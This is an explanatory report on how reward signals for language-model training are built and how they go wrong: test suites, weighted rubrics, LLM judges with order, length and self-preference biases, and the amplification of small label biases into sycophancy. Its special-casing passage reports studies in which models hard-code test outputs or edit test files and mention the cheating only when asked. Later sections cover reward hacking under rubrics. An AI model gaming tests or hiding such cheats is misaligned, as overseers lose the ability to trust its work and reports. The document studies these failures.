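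Programming problems need tests instead of reference answers. For one set of 7,655 contest problems, the official tests were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek threw out any test that a known correct submission failed, then chose from the rest those that exposed faults in known incorrect submissions. It could filter the tests this way only because it already had solutions that it knew to be right or wrong.

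A mistake at this stage does more damage than a mistake by a single labeller. If a reference answer is wrong, the program introduces label bias by marking down every correct answer to that question.

### What a test leaves unpunished

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5] and [4, 9, 7]. Again, two of eight answers pass. One is correct, but the other starts with 0 as the maximum and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number, so it returns 0 for any list of negative numbers. Both have an advantage of 1.73, and training makes both more likely. One of the failing functions finds the right number but prints it instead of returning it. Its advantage is −0.58, the same as that of a function that does nothing.

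A test with negative numbers would catch the faulty function, but somebody has to think of it. Other faults are harder to test for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a pass/fail reward carries no information about the quality of the reasoning behind an answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, but this didn't reduce its reward as long as the result was right. For R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a more natural style, gave these rewrites to a model as examples for rewriting more, and had people check the output. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

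An answer can also pass the tests without containing any method for solving the problem. A function could recognise the three test lists and return 3, 5 and 9, a trick called *special-casing*. Measuring how often models do this is hard because someone has to decide whether each pass was honest. Researchers have avoided this problem by setting tasks that no honest answer can pass. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 20 coding tasks, each with four tests that agree with the written specification and one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also say that the task is accepted when every test passes. The model has cheated if it edits the test file or if its code passes the contradictory test.

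*Truthgate* (2026) reports results from a similar benchmark for three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. The stronger models did not consistently cheat more or less than the weaker ones. When the models cheated of their own accord, they always did it by special-casing, so protecting the test file would not have stopped them. They admitted every cheat when asked, but almost never mentioned one otherwise. For one of the models, Sonnet, adding a one-sentence notice to the instructions cut cheating by 64–95%, depending on the wording, with no measurable loss of honest passes.

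These experiments show that current models can write such answers, which would get full reward from a training program that records only whether the tests pass. Because the experiments tested finished models, they don't show that verifiable rewards taught the models to cheat. Hidden tests would catch the crudest special-casing, since the policy can't write a special case for an input it hasn't seen, but they would miss a fault like the provisional maximum of 0 unless one of them happened to cover it.

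### Rubrics as a middle case

Many requirements are beyond any test suite. No program can run a medical answer and see whether it explains the risks clearly. For such tasks, a judge can check the answer against each criterion in a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat the verifiable reward as the simplest rubric, one with a single criterion that a program can check. With several criteria, the reward is a weighted sum:

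reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of their questions concerns a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. A model turned this into seven criteria:

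| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of the acidity) | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

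The weights add up to 5.3. Suppose one answer does everything on the list except that it recommends 400 mEq. It scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81. Another answer only recommends 150 mEq and explains that a faster correction would be dangerous. It meets three criteria and scores 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49, so training would favour the answer with the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A developer can group criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

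Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, although it hides how much each criterion counted. They trained a small open model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, the single-rating method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. (Both are relative improvements.)

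GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect answers that suit this judge. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but is stronger evidence of improvement, because those questions have known answers.

### Criteria written by experts and by models

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of feedback on 3,500 HealthBench prompts. Policies trained on expert-written rubrics scored 34.8% on held-out questions. Those trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it was not. A policy trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4%. Models can apparently write useful rubrics when someone supplies a good reference answer, and that answer is then the human contribution.

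A rubric can repeat errors in the question it is written for. For example, one question in a science dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. The model-written rubric requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers work and gives no credit for noticing that the word is wrong.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between expert and model criteria more directly in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each prompt, two expert annotators independently wrote criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. The same judges then chose the better answer under three conditions.

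| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because Zhang and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The gap of 22 to 28 points between using a judge's own rubric and using the experts' is therefore probably larger than it would be on ordinary prompts. Generating more rubrics for each prompt barely helped.

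In one study, five automatic methods for writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria. The method that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had curated. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the expert rubrics. Some of these may still have been reasonable, since the experts had cut their lists down to the essentials.

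The models often missed that a request could not be met as written. One user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts required an answer to ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which is unrealistic. The model-written rubric penalised the answer that acknowledged this and offered to handle a limited set of queries.

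Even with expert rubrics, the most accurate judge was wrong on about 15% of pairs. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

The results of the two studies are compatible because Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric writer a reference answer and measured average scores after training, while Zhang and colleagues gave it only the prompt and tested it on pairs likely to mislead. Other work also suggests that models write better criteria when they have human material to learn from. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models working from a prompt alone captured its general intent but missed the clinical detail in human-written rubrics, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helped. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first model-written rubrics scored a model's text 4.2 points above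 expert writing. After five rounds of revision against examples of expert writing, the rubrics scored the experts 2.76 points higher. The revising model had instructions to look for real quality and not for superficial signs of who wrote the text, but the shift in scores doesn't prove that it did.

Automatic methods are also improving without such help. *Rubricon* refines its rubrics by checking how often sample answers meet each criterion, and reports that they agree with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best competing automatic method. The figure doesn't measure the remaining gap between its rubrics and the experts'.

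### A flaw nobody listed

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an incomplete rubric. A user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to this question and two of them contain the mistake about Asia. All eight score 1, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to remove the mistake. If the rubric had a second criterion of equal weight, that the answer contain no geographical errors, the two faulty answers would score 0.5. They would then have an advantage of −1.73 and the other six would have 0.58, so training would strongly correct the mistake. A better judge could not make up for the missing criterion, because the judge already applied the rubric correctly.

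In this example the flaw merely survives, but it can also spread if answers that contain it tend to meet more of the listed criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical questions. They used a fairly accurate judge, since a model can also learn to exploit a weak one. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

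Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

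The evidence is correlational, and no people compared the answers, but it fits an odd result from Gunjal and colleagues, who removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics and found no change in the score. They suggest that models write weak pitfall criteria because it takes experience to foresee how an answer will go wrong. Expert rubrics also favor inclusion, though less strongly, with 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench rewarding it. A higher HealthBench score alone therefore doesn't show that a policy gives better medical answers.

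Yang and colleagues try to find the criteria missing from a rubric before training starts. A model writes an answer that meets the whole rubric but has a serious defect, a judge confirms the defect, and a reviser changes the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs up to seven times. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one go. One model fills nearly all of these roles, so a defect it can't recognise will probably remain.

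### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In R1's training, scores on checkable problems and on open-ended requests made their largest gains at different stages. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, which used checkable problems, accuracy on the AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Scores on two benchmarks of open-ended requests changed less, with AlpacaEval rising from 50.1 to 55.8 and Arena-Hard falling from 77.0 to 73.2. In the final stage, DeepSeek added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. AlpacaEval then rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose by less than two points.

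The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs labelled by another DeepSeek model, so the open-ended part of R1's training still relied on AI feedback. The gains may look larger than they were, because both benchmarks use models as judges and DeepSeek's labelling prompt followed the Arena-Hard format. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer training could lead to reward hacking. It acknowledges that reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing.

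In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also find that training on a model's own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, but that results degrade where they cannot. They rank sources of feedback from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that demonstrated improvements follow this order.

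The range of tasks that a program can check can change. For example, a proof checker can now supply the reward for proofs of the kind DeepSeek left out, provided that the model writes them in a formal language. Many tasks can be checked only in part, since a program can test what code does but not whether a colleague will understand it. Developers can usefully train for thousands of steps against a sound test, but with a learned reward they may have to stop after a few hundred.

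## How model-written labels go wrong

When no program can check an answer, developers often rely on a judge, and every judge makes mistakes. The harm from these mistakes depends less on how many there are than on whether they are biased in the same direction.

### Noise and bias in numbers

Suppose answer A should win 70% of comparisons with answer B, but a careless labeller records the wrong winner 20% of the time, regardless of which answer should win. A then wins 62% of the labels, with 56% coming from correctly labelled wins and 6% from mislabelled losses. This label noise shrinks A's lead but doesn't reverse it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A developer also needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

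Bias in the labels can make the worse answer win. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.3 units of reward, but the judge gives the other answer an extra 0.5 units because it is heavily padded. The worse answer now leads by 0.2, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will win about 55% of comparisons. With 100 labels on pairs like this, the padded answers win a majority about 82% of the time, and with 1,000 labels about 99.9% of the time. Collecting more labels therefore makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion, and training on them can strengthen the preference for padding.

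Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, relate this distinction to measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error affects a measurement's *reliability* and systematic error affects its *validity*. Reliability is easier to test because a developer can give the judge the same pair twice and see whether its choice changes. This test would not detect a systematic error such as always picking the longer answer, because the judge would make the same choice both times.

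Testing a judge's validity requires an outside standard, usually human labels, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that comparisons with these labels are weaker evidence than they seem. In one widely used benchmark, annotators saw several summaries at once and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Later studies compared judges' ratings with these, but gave the judges different definitions of fluency, different scales, or only one summary at a time.

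### Order

Researchers measure order bias by asking the judge about each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to three inexpensive models, using 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent judgements on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%.

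They then tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard set is closer to fine-tuning, where a judge usually compares two answers from the same policy.

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
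| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The students judged a sample of 50 questions. Different students saw the two orders, so their inconsistency reflects ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order. Even so, ten of the 13 judges were less consistent than the students on the hard set.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge in both orders and either average the results, as Lee and colleagues did in the Google trials, or record a tie when they conflict. Asking once, in a random order, takes half as many queries. An answer's position is then unrelated to its quality, so order bias becomes noise. Neither method can show which answer is better when the judge picks whichever comes first.

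Judges also contradict themselves across pairs. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those choices must be wrong. Feng and colleagues counted the fewest judgements that would have to change to rank six answers to a question consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, needed about four changes among its 30 judgements per question on the hard set. This count gives a minimum number of errors and requires no human labels, but the remaining judgements could also be wrong.

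Judges seem to be inconsistent partly because they apply different standards to different pairs. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, inconsistency between the two answer orders fell by 16.1%. Having several copies of a model debate the answers usually increased inconsistency, and on easy pairs it more than doubled one small model's inconsistency.

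### Length and style

A judge has a length bias if it favours longer answers more than their content justifies. Researchers can test for this by adding filler to answers, or by measuring how closely a judge's ratings follow word count.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made a measurement of this second kind. Three leading models rated the verbosity of 2,500 answers from 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The judges' average rating for each model correlated with its average word count at r = .87, compared with .44 for people. (A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.)

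These ratings suggest that the judges treated verbosity as little more than length, whereas people's ratings followed the number of disclaimers (.41) almost as closely as the number of words. They don't prove that the judges reward length, because the judges were rating verbosity, not quality.

Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap, however. The ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only .31, so the expected correlation would have been about .56 even if people had reacted only to length. The standard correction for this noise raises the human figure from .44 to about .79. The real difference between people and judges is therefore probably much smaller than the published one.

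The usual remedy for length bias is to estimate how much a judge's choices depend on length and subtract that effect, much as Lee and colleagues adjusted their human raters' results. This can overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as explaining a drug's side effects.

Style bias is harder to isolate, since a change of tone or layout can also make an answer clearer. The cleanest test is to rewrite an answer in another style without changing its content and see whether the judge's choice changes. Researchers can also check whether a judge's rating of one quality depends on another. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. A well-written summary can score highly for relevance even if it leaves out the main point.

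Surface features can have a small average effect on recent judges. Contreras also had the judges rate how responsive each answer was, or how well it adapted to and engaged with the user. Across the 2,500 answers, these ratings correlated with length, formatting and exclamation marks at .16 or less. But a small average effect can still decide a close comparison, which may partly explain why judges without a rubric did so badly on the difficult pairs in RubricBench. The usual remedy is to ask about each criterion separately, which makes it harder for one attractive feature to influence the whole verdict.

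### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers it wrote itself. Counting how often it picks its own answers proves little, because a strong model often does write the better answer.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. In one pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers, once in each order.

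LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. The researchers also gave it pairs written entirely by other models and designated one answer in each as the target. It chose the target both times in 43% of these pairs. The researchers use the difference, 31 percentage points, as the measure of its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with a score of −23, meaning it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

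Under this method, a judge that tends to choose detailed answers, and also writes them, would appear to favour itself even if authorship had no effect on its choices. The baseline corrects for judges whose choices depend on the order of the answers, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of this kind of stylistic preference.

#### A control for difficult questions

Other researchers had looked only at questions that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly. A judge that chooses its own answer to one of these questions is certainly mistaken, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that these questions are also difficult for the judge. It might choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right.

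The researchers control for question difficulty by running two comparisons. Suppose the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gets a question wrong on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers show it this wrong answer next to another model's correct one and record the probability that it votes for its own. They then replace its answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability that it votes for that one. Because the judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, they count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

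| Judge and test | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B votes for other models' wrong answers almost exactly as often as for its own, but without the control it seems to have a substantial bias towards itself.

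Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Their descriptions of the overall result are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they write that 51% of the examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that most of the bias remains. But in the introduction they attribute 89.6% of the measured bias to the judge's uncertainty, and in the conclusion they write that only 10.4% exceeds the control.

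Their detailed results support the second account. Across 50 combinations of a task and an open-weight judge (one whose parameters are public), the percentage reductions in measured bias average 89.6%, but some exceed 100%. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the bias went from 18.7% to −12.6%, which counts as a reduction of 167%. Cases like this offset smaller reductions in the judges that still clearly favour themselves, which tend to be the larger models. With the control, judges showed no self-preference or a negative one in 44% of the experiments.

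The control isn't perfect, since one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. But the results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. A more serious limitation is that they relied on other models to decide which answer was worse in the open-ended tasks.

For training, the middle column of the table matters more than the last. A vote for a wrong answer produces a bad label whoever wrote the answer, and when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, other models' wrong answers had a 42% chance of being chosen over correct ones. Using another judge of similar ability would remove the self-preference but not the larger problem of votes for wrong answers. Self-preference also matters less when the same policy wrote both answers, because the judge can't favour one based on who wrote it. It matters more when a developer compares answers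 from different models, or uses a judge to decide whether a finished policy has improved.

#### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

In these experiments, a judge could recognise its own work only from the content or style. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when researchers tell the judge who wrote something, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026). To keep writing style out of the test, they had the models judge text that none of them had written. Ten recent models each chose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

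When the judges were not told the source of the selections, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This result depended on excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. With them included, a small self-preference remained.

The researchers then labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was true half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.29–0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, and all ten judges favoured that label. The true source made almost no difference. Under the "own" label, judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91. Under the "another language model" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

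Hiding the source is an easy remedy when a developer collects labels on separate pairs of answers. It is harder when a model reviews its own earlier answer in the same conversation, as in the critique stage of Constitutional AI, because the format shows who wrote it. Chae and colleagues didn't test that situation, and their task, rating lists of story ideas, differs considerably from judging ordinary answers.

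Other remedies work only partly. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges compare each pair separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to reason in writing before choosing is less dependable. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, particularly for Qwen models.

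### Questions the judge can't answer

The high rate of votes for wrong answers raises the question of how well a model can grade work that it couldn't do itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Free Labels*, using 160 business and finance questions. Financial professionals spent about an hour on each, writing and checking the question and a reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, collected answers to all 200 from six models, and had people mark each answer correct or incorrect.

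In one accounting question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April for a total of $21,000, and the task is to find the effect on its accounts for the year to 31 December. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so the correct answer is nine months' cost, $7,875. If a judge leaves out the April start date and calculates $10,500, it will mark the correct answer wrong and accept any answer that makes the same mistake.

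The results fit this explanation. Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own answer to each question and use that answer as a reference when choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. They measured its agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.86 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

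A reference written by an expert largely solved the problem. With such references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without them. Sometimes a person can verify a model's answer instead of writing the reference. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.69 when the judge had expert references and 0.61 when it had GPT-4o's own answers, verified by people. Agreement fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with references that people had altered to make them wrong, so a bad reference is worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues also found bad references in MT-Bench, where 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied as references were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

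This is compatible with the Google trial, in which a policy improved by learning from a copy of itself, because the tasks were different. A judge can often tell which of two replies is more helpful without solving anything, but to choose between two figures for the telephone lease, it has to do the accounting or compare them with someone else's answer.

A reference answer may not be enough when a good answer can take many forms. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, compared an LLM judge with human legal experts. They tested three models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the 2025 qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case.

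Karp and colleagues tested three models on a legal examination. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but the official examining committee failed all of them on the written part. The researchers found incorrect citations of the law and weak arguments in the models' work. A model judge's grades often differed from the committee's. The models had also scored fairly well in trial runs on past papers, so automatic grading gave little warning that they would fail. One examination with three models is too little to estimate how often model judges and lawyers disagree, but it shows that a model judge can be misleading on work where developers would most like to save experts' time.

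### Errors that judges share

A developer might try to correct one judge's mistakes by adding more judges and taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 21 such judges, it is right more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose the judges share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on the same 15% of pairs, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each judge is still right 75% of the time, but a majority vote of three is now right only 82% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that figure above 85%.

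Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how alike models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), allows for this:

κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

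If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both would choose the correct option on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore about 65%. If two models with this accuracy instead choose the same option on 80% of questions, κₚ is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also depends on whether the models are equally confident.

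Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of .84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of .35 to .65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% compared with 51%).

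Choosing a judge from a different developer may not help much. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The models are now several generations old, and the test used only multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current judges or open-ended tasks. If it does, the members of a panel of the best judges are the most likely to miss the same errors.

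Feng and colleagues tested panels of judges and found only small gains. On hard pairs, the best of three strong judges had an inconsistency rate of 25.0%, and combining all three reduced it to 24.5%. For three weaker judges, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. But consistency is a poor test of a panel, because judges with the same bias can be perfectly consistent.

Agreement between judges has the same weakness. Contreras also had the 25 models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. The models' self-ratings for responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings of their answers, but at only .18 with people's ratings. Length and formatting did not explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. With only 25 models, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it points to a standard of good behaviour that the judges and the models share and people may not. Comparing the judges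 only with one another would not reveal this.

A model's labels can be more useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model being trained on them. Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models initially averaged 75.1% accuracy, and the smaller ones averaged 79.2% after training on each task. Training on the smaller models' labels raised the larger models' average to 82.5%. The gains were greatest where the two models' mistakes differed most, though this relationship was much weaker after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

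A developer choosing a panel of judges can therefore look for different weaknesses as well as high scores. To measure those weaknesses, the developer needs questions with known answers. For open-ended work, this usually requires a sample that people have labelled, which the developer can also use to correct statistically for the judges' errors.

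## How training enlarges a small bias in the labels

Training can turn a judge's slight preference for padded answers into a much stronger one in the model. It makes every high-scoring answer more likely, so a trait that earns a small bonus can spread from a minority of answers to most of them. The formula for the best policy shows when this happens and how far the trait spreads.

### When a trait grows

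If training reaches the exact solution given earlier, the policy's probability for each answer y is

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) ÷ Z

Here π_base is the starting model. The factor e^(β × r) weights each answer, and Z is the average weight over the starting model's answers.

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer is padded and 0 if it isn't, so that the average of g is the share of padded answers. After training, this share is the starting model's average of g × e^(β × r), divided by Z. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, subtract the original share and get

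change in share = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) ÷ Z

The covariance is positive when the starting model's padded answers have a higher average weight than its other answers. Z is always positive, so padding becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, and rarer when it is negative. The same rule applies to any other trait, whether or not anyone meant to reward it and whether people or models wrote the labels.

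For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after training = odds before × (average weight with the trait ÷ average weight without it)

### From 20% to 65%

Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers and picks the padded one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. If 20% of the starting model's answers are padded, the odds of padding are 0.25.

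At β = 10, a padded answer has e^(10 × 0.2) ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an equally good answer without padding. The odds of a padded answer rise to about 1.86, so 65% of the trained policy's answers are padded. With the same bias in the judge, the share would be 23% at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 93% at β = 20.

The example assumes that the reward model learned the judge's preference exactly, that every padded answer gets the same bonus, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that quality varies the same way among padded and unpadded answers, so that its effect cancels out. If padding made answers worse in ways the judge noticed, the bonus would shrink or disappear. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which limits how much the bias grows.

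The starting share matters too. If only 1% of answers were padded at first, the share at β = 10 would be 7%, and if none were, it would stay at zero.

A trait that shrinks under weak pressure can grow under strong pressure. At small β, only the average rewards of the two groups matter, but as β increases, the highest-scoring answers dominate. Suppose 99% of padded answers score 0.1 below the unpadded ones, but 1% score 1 point above them. Starting from 20%, padding falls to 19% at β = 1, then rises to 34% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. A developer who checked for padding only after a short training run under weak pressure would conclude that the reward reduced it.

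### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-N selection*, and a larger N means stronger optimisation pressure. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For that answer to win, each of the other N − 1 must score no higher, which has a probability of U^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by N × U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that

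change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

When the highest-scoring of N = 16 sampled answers is chosen, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes about 7.4 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never chosen. Traits common among the top-scoring answers therefore become more common, as they do in reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so even a tiny bonus can decide between answers that are otherwise equal. If the answers differ only in padding, the best of five is padded whenever at least one of the five is. With 20% of answers padded at the start, that happens 67% of the time, whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.02. A small bonus matters less when the answers vary a lot in quality.

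### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed this analysis to explain *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In their account, if human labelers tend to choose answers that agree with a mistaken user over answers that correct the mistake, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training amplifies this bias.

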